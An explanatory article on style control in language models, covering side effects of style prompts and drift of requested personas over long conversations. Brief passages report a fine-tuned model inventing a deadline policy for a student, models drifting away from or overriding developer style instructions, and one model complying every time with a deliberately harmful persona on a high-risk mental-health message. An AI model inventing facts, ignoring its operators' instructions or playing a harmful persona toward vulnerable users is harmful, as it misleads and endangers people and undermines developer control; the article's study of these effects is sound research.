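In one printed example, Llama was asked to write an argument about online privacy with no humour and with persuasiveness at level 3. Its reply still included a joke, comparing life online to the television show "Big Brother", "minus the cool prize money". When asked only for no humour, the model wrote a sober paragraph. It may have used the joke to persuade, or the word "humour" next to another request may have been enough to prompt one.

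The second quality stayed at the same level in all five versions, so changes in its level can't explain the fall in control. Simply having a second request in the prompt seems to cause some of the fall. The tests did not include a second request about something other than style, such as the topic, so the problem may be following two instructions at once rather than combining two styles. People checked very little of the judging. Three people reviewed six rankings each and gave the judge 14 points out of 18 for agreement.

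### Is a side effect a fault?

Sometimes a side effect is part of what the requested style means. "Empathetic" and "caring" are close to synonyms, so a prompt that makes replies more empathetic would be expected to make them more caring too. Trying to separate such qualities can weaken the one you want. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* reports that when Gemma-4-31B was asked to be "impartial but not professional", its win rate for professionalism fell from 55% to 20%, as intended, but its win rate for impartiality also fell, from 75% to 39%. The instruction not to be professional seems to have removed some of what made the replies sound impartial.

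If asking for a friendly reply makes it less professional, that is more plausibly a fault, because a reply can be both. Many doctors are both, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite improved on both when the prompt asked for both. But whether it is a fault depends on what "professional" means, and the judge was asked which reply was more professional without being given a definition. A friendly reply will almost certainly lose if the word means restrained, but if it means competent, there is no obvious reason why an exclamation mark should matter. A written definition for the judge, like the rubrics that Song and colleagues used, would show which kind of professionalism had suffered.

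What the developer asked for also matters. Labroo and colleagues argue that if users can tell two qualities apart, a model should follow separate requests for them, however closely it connects the two. This is convincing when the prompt names both qualities. If the prompt is only "be friendly", it doesn't specify how professional the reply should be, but the reply will still have some level of professionalism.

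When a user asks for a rewrite, it is reasonable to assume they want everything else left alone. A reply can only be compared with the model's default style, which the developer didn't choose and may not like. If that default is too stiff, becoming less professional could be an improvement. The 37.6% for Llama-3.1-8B shows that its friendly replies differed from its usual ones, but only a person who knows what the assistant is for can judge whether they were worse. The researchers also note that their score doesn't show whether a change is harmful or contrary to what the developer intended.

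Changes in the facts are easier to judge. After preference fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B told the student who wanted more time that the deadline was firm, although the student hadn't said so. Inventing a deadline policy isn't part of being "friendly" or "professional" under any definition, so this is a fault in any assistant. The win rates wouldn't reflect it, because factual accuracy isn't among the 13 qualities.

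A developer can avoid some of these arguments by deciding in advance which qualities must not change and scoring them along with the requested style. The prompt can also describe the wanted combination more precisely than a single adjective does. For the two cases they studied closely, the researchers suggest asking for "warm but formal" replies, and for expert replies that give the answer first and the caveats last.

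## Whether the style lasts through a conversation

Most of the experiments so far scored one reply to one message, but users usually write back. Researchers use "drift" for the gradual loss of a requested behaviour over a conversation, and style drift is the weakening of a requested style. If a bank's assistant is formal in its first reply and chatty in its fortieth, there are three possible reasons:

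- The model no longer receives the style prompt. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context, and the software may delete the oldest part of a long conversation, prompt included. Xu and Sheng tested this in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*.
- The model still receives the prompt, but the prompt has less influence on the replies. The longest test is by Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, and *DIAL* includes a shorter one.
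- The user has asked for something else. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested a formal style against users who kept asking for a casual one.

The fix depends on why the style changed. A developer can put back a missing prompt or repeat a weak one, but if the user asked for a casual reply, the change may not be a problem.

### When the prompt is cut off

Xu and Sheng had Llama-3-8B-Instruct hold conversations of up to 40 turns that mixed small talk with questions that needed long answers. They limited the context to 8,192 tokens and deleted the oldest text first. They gave the style prompt only once, at the start. Style accuracy stayed high until about turn 36, when the software deleted the prompt, and then fell to 0%.

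Repeating the prompt at every turn preserved the style, but the copies took up 40% of the context, which was full by turn 23. Xu and Sheng's weight edit, which needs no prompt, kept the style in more than 98% of replies. It increased the usable length of a conversation by a little over half, from 23 turns to 36, though they write that it effectively doubles the length.

The sudden fall to zero is odd, because the context still contained dozens of replies in the requested style when the prompt disappeared, and a model would normally imitate at least some of them. Xu and Sheng don't discuss this.

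We can conclude little from the test about systems that always keep the system prompt. Software can delete the oldest messages but keep one copy of the prompt, which Xu and Sheng did not try. The prompt was roughly 130 tokens long, judging by the turns at which the context filled up, so a permanent copy would have used less than 2% of the context. Their result is mildly reassuring for such systems, because the style lasted for 35 turns while the prompt was present, though their lenient judge would have missed a gradual weakening.

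### When the prompt is still there

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that models such as LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted from their system prompts within eight rounds of conversation. The paper attributes this partly to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. As the conversation grows, the attention is spread over more tokens. If every token had equal weight, a 100-token prompt would get half the total in a context of 200 tokens and 1% in a context of 10,000. Real weights are far from equal, but the prompt's share can still shrink.

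Newer models drift too. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, a system prompt describing a student with ADHD. The student told a friend about the school day in a conversation of 28 messages, half of them the student's. After every fourth message, four judges rated the student's symptoms from 0 to 54. Without any reminder, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

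Repeating the full description slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. The best method, which slowed it by 87%, used another model to compare the student's recent behaviour with the first few messages and write a specific correction. But that model received ratings on the same scale that Leins and colleagues used to measure success, so some of the gain may be specific to that scale.

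Symptoms are not quite a style, and they could depend on the subject of the conversation. The judges saw only the latest four messages, and a student who has finished describing a chaotic lesson may have fewer symptoms to mention. Roughly 8 of the 20 points disappeared between the fourth and eighth messages, when the context was still short.

A model that breaks an instruction may still remember it. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested seven models on personas, formats and other lasting rules, at up to 12 turns. When a model broke a rule, they copied the conversation at that point and asked the model to restate the rule. In 70 of 79 failures, it could. Repeating the rule led to a full recovery in 53% to 100% of failures, depending on the model, so a reminder can work even when the model hasn't forgotten the rule.

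Six of these seven models kept to a persona at least 94% of the time, and Gemini-3.1-Pro did so 78% of the time. These figures are approximate, since the paper gives the average for personas as 95.2% in one place and 89.7% in another. *SEQUOR* (2026), which also tests long conversations, found that accuracy falls as the conversation gets longer, even when the model has only one instruction to follow.

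### Sarcastic and cold replies over 100 turns

Reani and colleagues used much longer conversations. They had DeepSeek-V3 write the user's side of 100 conversations in advance, with 100 user messages in each. The conversations were divided equally among entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash each answered every message under three conditions, which produced 90,000 replies. Because the user messages were fixed, the simulated users could not object to the assistant's manner or ask for a different one.

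One condition was the default persona, with no style prompt. The sarcastic prompt instructed the model to give good advice in an impatient, mocking manner, and included the line "Try to piss the user off". The cold prompt instructed it to sound like a machine, with a formal, emotionally neutral tone and no empathy. Both prompts contained three sample dialogues.

A judge model, also DeepSeek-V3, scored each reply from 1 to 7 on five qualities: harm, negative emotion, inappropriate communication, empathic language and human-likeness. It received the user's latest message and the reply, but not the persona prompt. To calibrate the judge, five people rated 36 replies and explained their ratings, and three of these examples were included with each new reply. On a separate set, the judge's scores correlated with the average human rating at 0.88 to 0.97 for the first four qualities, but only 0.54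 for human-likeness.

The examples are a possible source of error. According to the paper, the software chose them to match the persona, the subject and the stage of the conversation. The judge may therefore have compared early and late replies with different examples, which could create a trend or hide one.

The sarcastic and cold prompts both worked at first. Over the first 33 turns, sarcastic replies scored 3.4 to 4.6 points higher than default replies for inappropriate communication, depending on the model, and cold replies scored 2.6 to 3.2 points lower for empathic language. Both styles then weakened. Over 100 turns, inappropriate communication in the sarcastic replies fell by about 3 points for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, but by only 0.15 for Gemini. Empathic language in the cold replies rose by 0.82 points for DeepSeek-V3, 0.63 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.48 for Gemini.

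To find out whether the replies were returning to the model's usual manner, Reani and colleagues compared each one with the same model's default reply to the same message:

distance = |score with the persona − score without it|

They averaged this over harm, negative emotion and inappropriate communication for the sarcastic persona, and over empathic language and human-likeness for the cold one. The last column is calculated from their averages:

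| Persona and model | Distance, early turns | Distance, late turns | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic, DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 42% |
| Sarcastic, GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 39% |
| Sarcastic, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 96% |
| Cold, DeepSeek-V3 | 2.71 | 1.96 | 72% |
| Cold, GPT-4o-mini | 2.61 | 2.12 | 81% |
| Cold, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2.97 | 2.51 | 85% |

Two of the models lost most of their sarcasm, but all three kept most of their coldness. Near the end of a 100-turn conversation, the cold style was still at least 72% as far from the default as it had been earlier, so Reani and colleagues overstate the change in the cold persona when they describe it as an "inability to stably opt out" of emotional or human-like replies.

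Comparing replies with those of the default persona is useful because the user's messages change over a conversation, and any assistant might answer the later ones differently. But the distance can also shrink because the default replies change. For DeepSeek-V3's cold persona, both scores rose by 0.82 points, yet the distance from the default fell by 1.15. If the cold replies scored below the default ones throughout, the default replies must have become about 0.33 points less warm and human-like. The same calculation for the other two models suggests that 29% to 42% of the apparent return to the default was the default replies moving towards the cold style.

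The size of the drift also depended on the subject. These are the estimated changes in distance over 100 turns, averaged over the three models:

| Subject | Sarcastic | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | −1.02 | −0.60 |
| Finance | −2.45 | −0.61 |
| Medicine | −1.96 | −0.92 |
| Mental health | −1.61 | −1.29 |

The sarcastic replies softened most in conversations about finance, and the cold ones warmed most in conversations about mental health. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives smaller changes, such as −0.29 for cold replies about entertainment, but only the appendix figures agree with the results for each model.)

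### Did the prompt stay in the context?

A missing system prompt could also have caused this drift. Reani and colleagues used a sliding window, which drops older text as a conversation grows, but they don't report the window's length or whether the system prompt always stayed inside it. If the prompt dropped out, their experiment partly repeats Xu and Sheng's.

The results suggest that losing the prompts was not the main cause. The software presumably treated both prompts alike, so losing them should have ended the coldness as well as the sarcasm. But DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini kept most of their coldness, and Gemini kept almost all of its sarcasm. Without a prompt, they could have done so only by imitating their own earlier replies. Logging the exact text sent to the model at turn 100 would settle the question, so a developer who runs a similar test should do that first.

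### Stating a request once or every time

*DIAL* is mainly about an add-on for adjusting the strength of an instruction, but it also tests prompts. The researchers instructed Gemma-2-9B to express a concept such as Shakespeare while answering ten requests in one conversation. They put the instruction either in the first user message only or in every user message. Two judges scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept.

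When the instruction appeared once, the average score was 1.44 for the first reply, 0.64 for the second and 0.20 for the tenth. A model with no instruction scored 0.16, so the instruction had almost no effect by the tenth reply. When the instruction appeared in every message, the tenth reply scored 1.27. The score for the add-on, which acts on every token, also fell from 1.55 to 0.69 when the concept was set only once.

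*DIAL* attributes the loss to attention that decays as the conversation grows. But more than half of the effect was gone by the second reply, when the conversation was still very short. The model may have taken the instruction to apply only to the first request. If someone asks for a reminder to drink water in the style of Shakespeare and then asks about the weather, an ordinary forecast is a reasonable answer. Zhu and Yuan avoid this ambiguity by testing only standing instructions, such as "For the rest of this search, recommend only Spanish restaurants".

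The test is therefore weak evidence about system prompts, which developers write to cover the whole conversation. It is more relevant to users who set a style in their first message. They should say they want the style to last, or repeat the instruction.

### When the user asks for something else

Dongre and colleagues tested conversations in which the user's requests conflicted with the style prompt. In the system prompt, they told the model to rewrite a passage at every turn in exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within a word limit, and said these constraints were mandatory. The user asked for a slightly more conversational version at the second turn and a personal anecdote at the third, and pushed harder for informality after that. Each conversation lasted eight turns, and in some the researchers restated the constraints partway through.

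They did not measure formality. They measured how far the model's next-token probabilities, q, differed from those of GPT-4.1, p, which served as a reference:

D = Σ q(y) × ln[q(y) / p(y)]

The sum runs over every possible next token y, and D is zero if the two models agree completely. Suppose the tested model opens with "That is" 95% of the time and "Ugh, that is" 5% of the time, while GPT-4.1's figures are 60% and 40%. Treating each opening as one token, D is 0.33. If the two models swap figures, so that the tested model is the less formal one, D is 0.56. D is positive in both cases, and you can't tell from either value which model is more formal. In the one conversation printed in the paper, the smaller Llama model breaks the word limit, and its tone remains academic.

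D went up and down over the eight turns without growing steadily. Dongre and colleagues conclude that drift settles at an equilibrium, and that reminders can lower it. To estimate the equilibrium, they fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

change in D = a + b × D

The equilibrium, −a/b, is the value at which the expected change is zero. With reminders, it fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama-3.1-70B, although the paper describes the shift as consistently downward.

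The fitted lines are also weak evidence of a force that pulls the model back. If D were an independent random number at every turn, with a constant average, an unusually high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the slope b would be about −1 without any such force. Three of the six published slopes are between −0.96 and −1.05. The data still support the simpler observation that D did not keep growing, but they cover only eight turns.

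Whether a less formal reply is a failure depends on how binding the prompt's style rules are. This system prompt calls its rules mandatory, so a model that becomes chatty has broken them. But many developers set a tone only as a starting point, and OpenAI lets an instruction in the conversation override the personality that a user has chosen for ChatGPT. When the tone is only a starting point, a casual reply to someone who asked for one is correct. The formality score would fall in both cases, so the developer has to decide in advance which changes of style a user may request.

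That decision also affects reminders. Zhu and Yuan tested a method that repeats the original rule and checks the reply against it, in conversations where the user had since changed or withdrawn the rule. The method enforced the outdated rule in 74.3% of cases. When they also updated the stored rule, this fell to zero. A bank that repeats "reply formally" at every turn may override a customer who has asked for plainer language.

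### Who should set a model's manner?

Reani and colleagues see drift as a question of who controls how a model treats people. They distinguish three kinds of limit on a style prompt. Companies may block a harmful persona, which they consider plausibly justified, and models may soften a rude one, which they find understandable. They object to the third kind, where a neutral and distant style becomes warmer even though the prompt forbids it.

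Reani and colleagues treat the system prompt as the strongest control that a user or developer has over style. If a style fades even when the system prompt requests it, weaker settings may offer only the appearance of choice. People can have good reasons to want distance, especially from an assistant that advises them on money or health, and earlier research links warm, human-like assistants to misplaced trust and emotional dependence. They therefore want companies to say which limits are fixed for safety and which are only defaults, and to offer a lasting way to turn off emotional language.

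However, a return to warmth can protect people, most obviously in mental health. Someone who describes a panic attack to a machine-like assistant may need reassurance more than a numbered list of actions. That person may not have chosen the cold style, because developers usually write the system prompt. In that case, the drift limits the developer's choice but may serve the user's interests. Reani and colleagues partly agree, writing that some users benefit from warm and supportive replies and that their concern is with one manner becoming mandatory.

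The evidence for a protective effect is mixed. Cold replies warmed most in conversations about mental health, and Zhu and Yuan found that emotionally charged messages from the user triggered 71% of the failures to keep a role or persona, which suggests that models sometimes drop a persona in response to distress. But the changes that Reani and colleagues measured built up over 100 turns, and a safeguard should work as soon as the user needs it. Sarcasm, which is probably more hurtful than coldness, also softened less in conversations about mental health than in those about finance.

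A model that stops following a style prompt may not return to a stable default. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the activations of three models in long conversations and found that the models moved away from their usual assistant persona most often when discussing therapy and philosophy, and stayed stable when discussing coding. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), in a summary of this work, lists vulnerable users among those with whom models drift most.

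A model that keeps following its prompt can also be dangerous. In a separate test, Reani and colleagues prompted each model to adopt a deliberately harmful persona and sent it the same high-risk message about mental health 100 times. DeepSeek's service blocked every attempt and GPT-4o-mini refused or overrode every one, but Gemini, the model that kept its sarcasm for 100 turns, complied every time.

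Reani and colleagues attribute the warming to the way companies train their models, but it could be unintended. If a prompt loses influence, the replies will move towards the model's default style, which is warm and polite for these models. Both of the lasting styles in the experiment were less pleasant than the default, so the results cannot show whether prompts weaken in general or the models drift specifically towards warmth. Asking for a style much warmer than the default would help. If those replies cooled at a similar rate, the explanation would be a weakening prompt, and repeating the prompt might be enough to maintain the style. If they stayed warm while the cold replies warmed up, the case that training imposes a particular manner would be much stronger.
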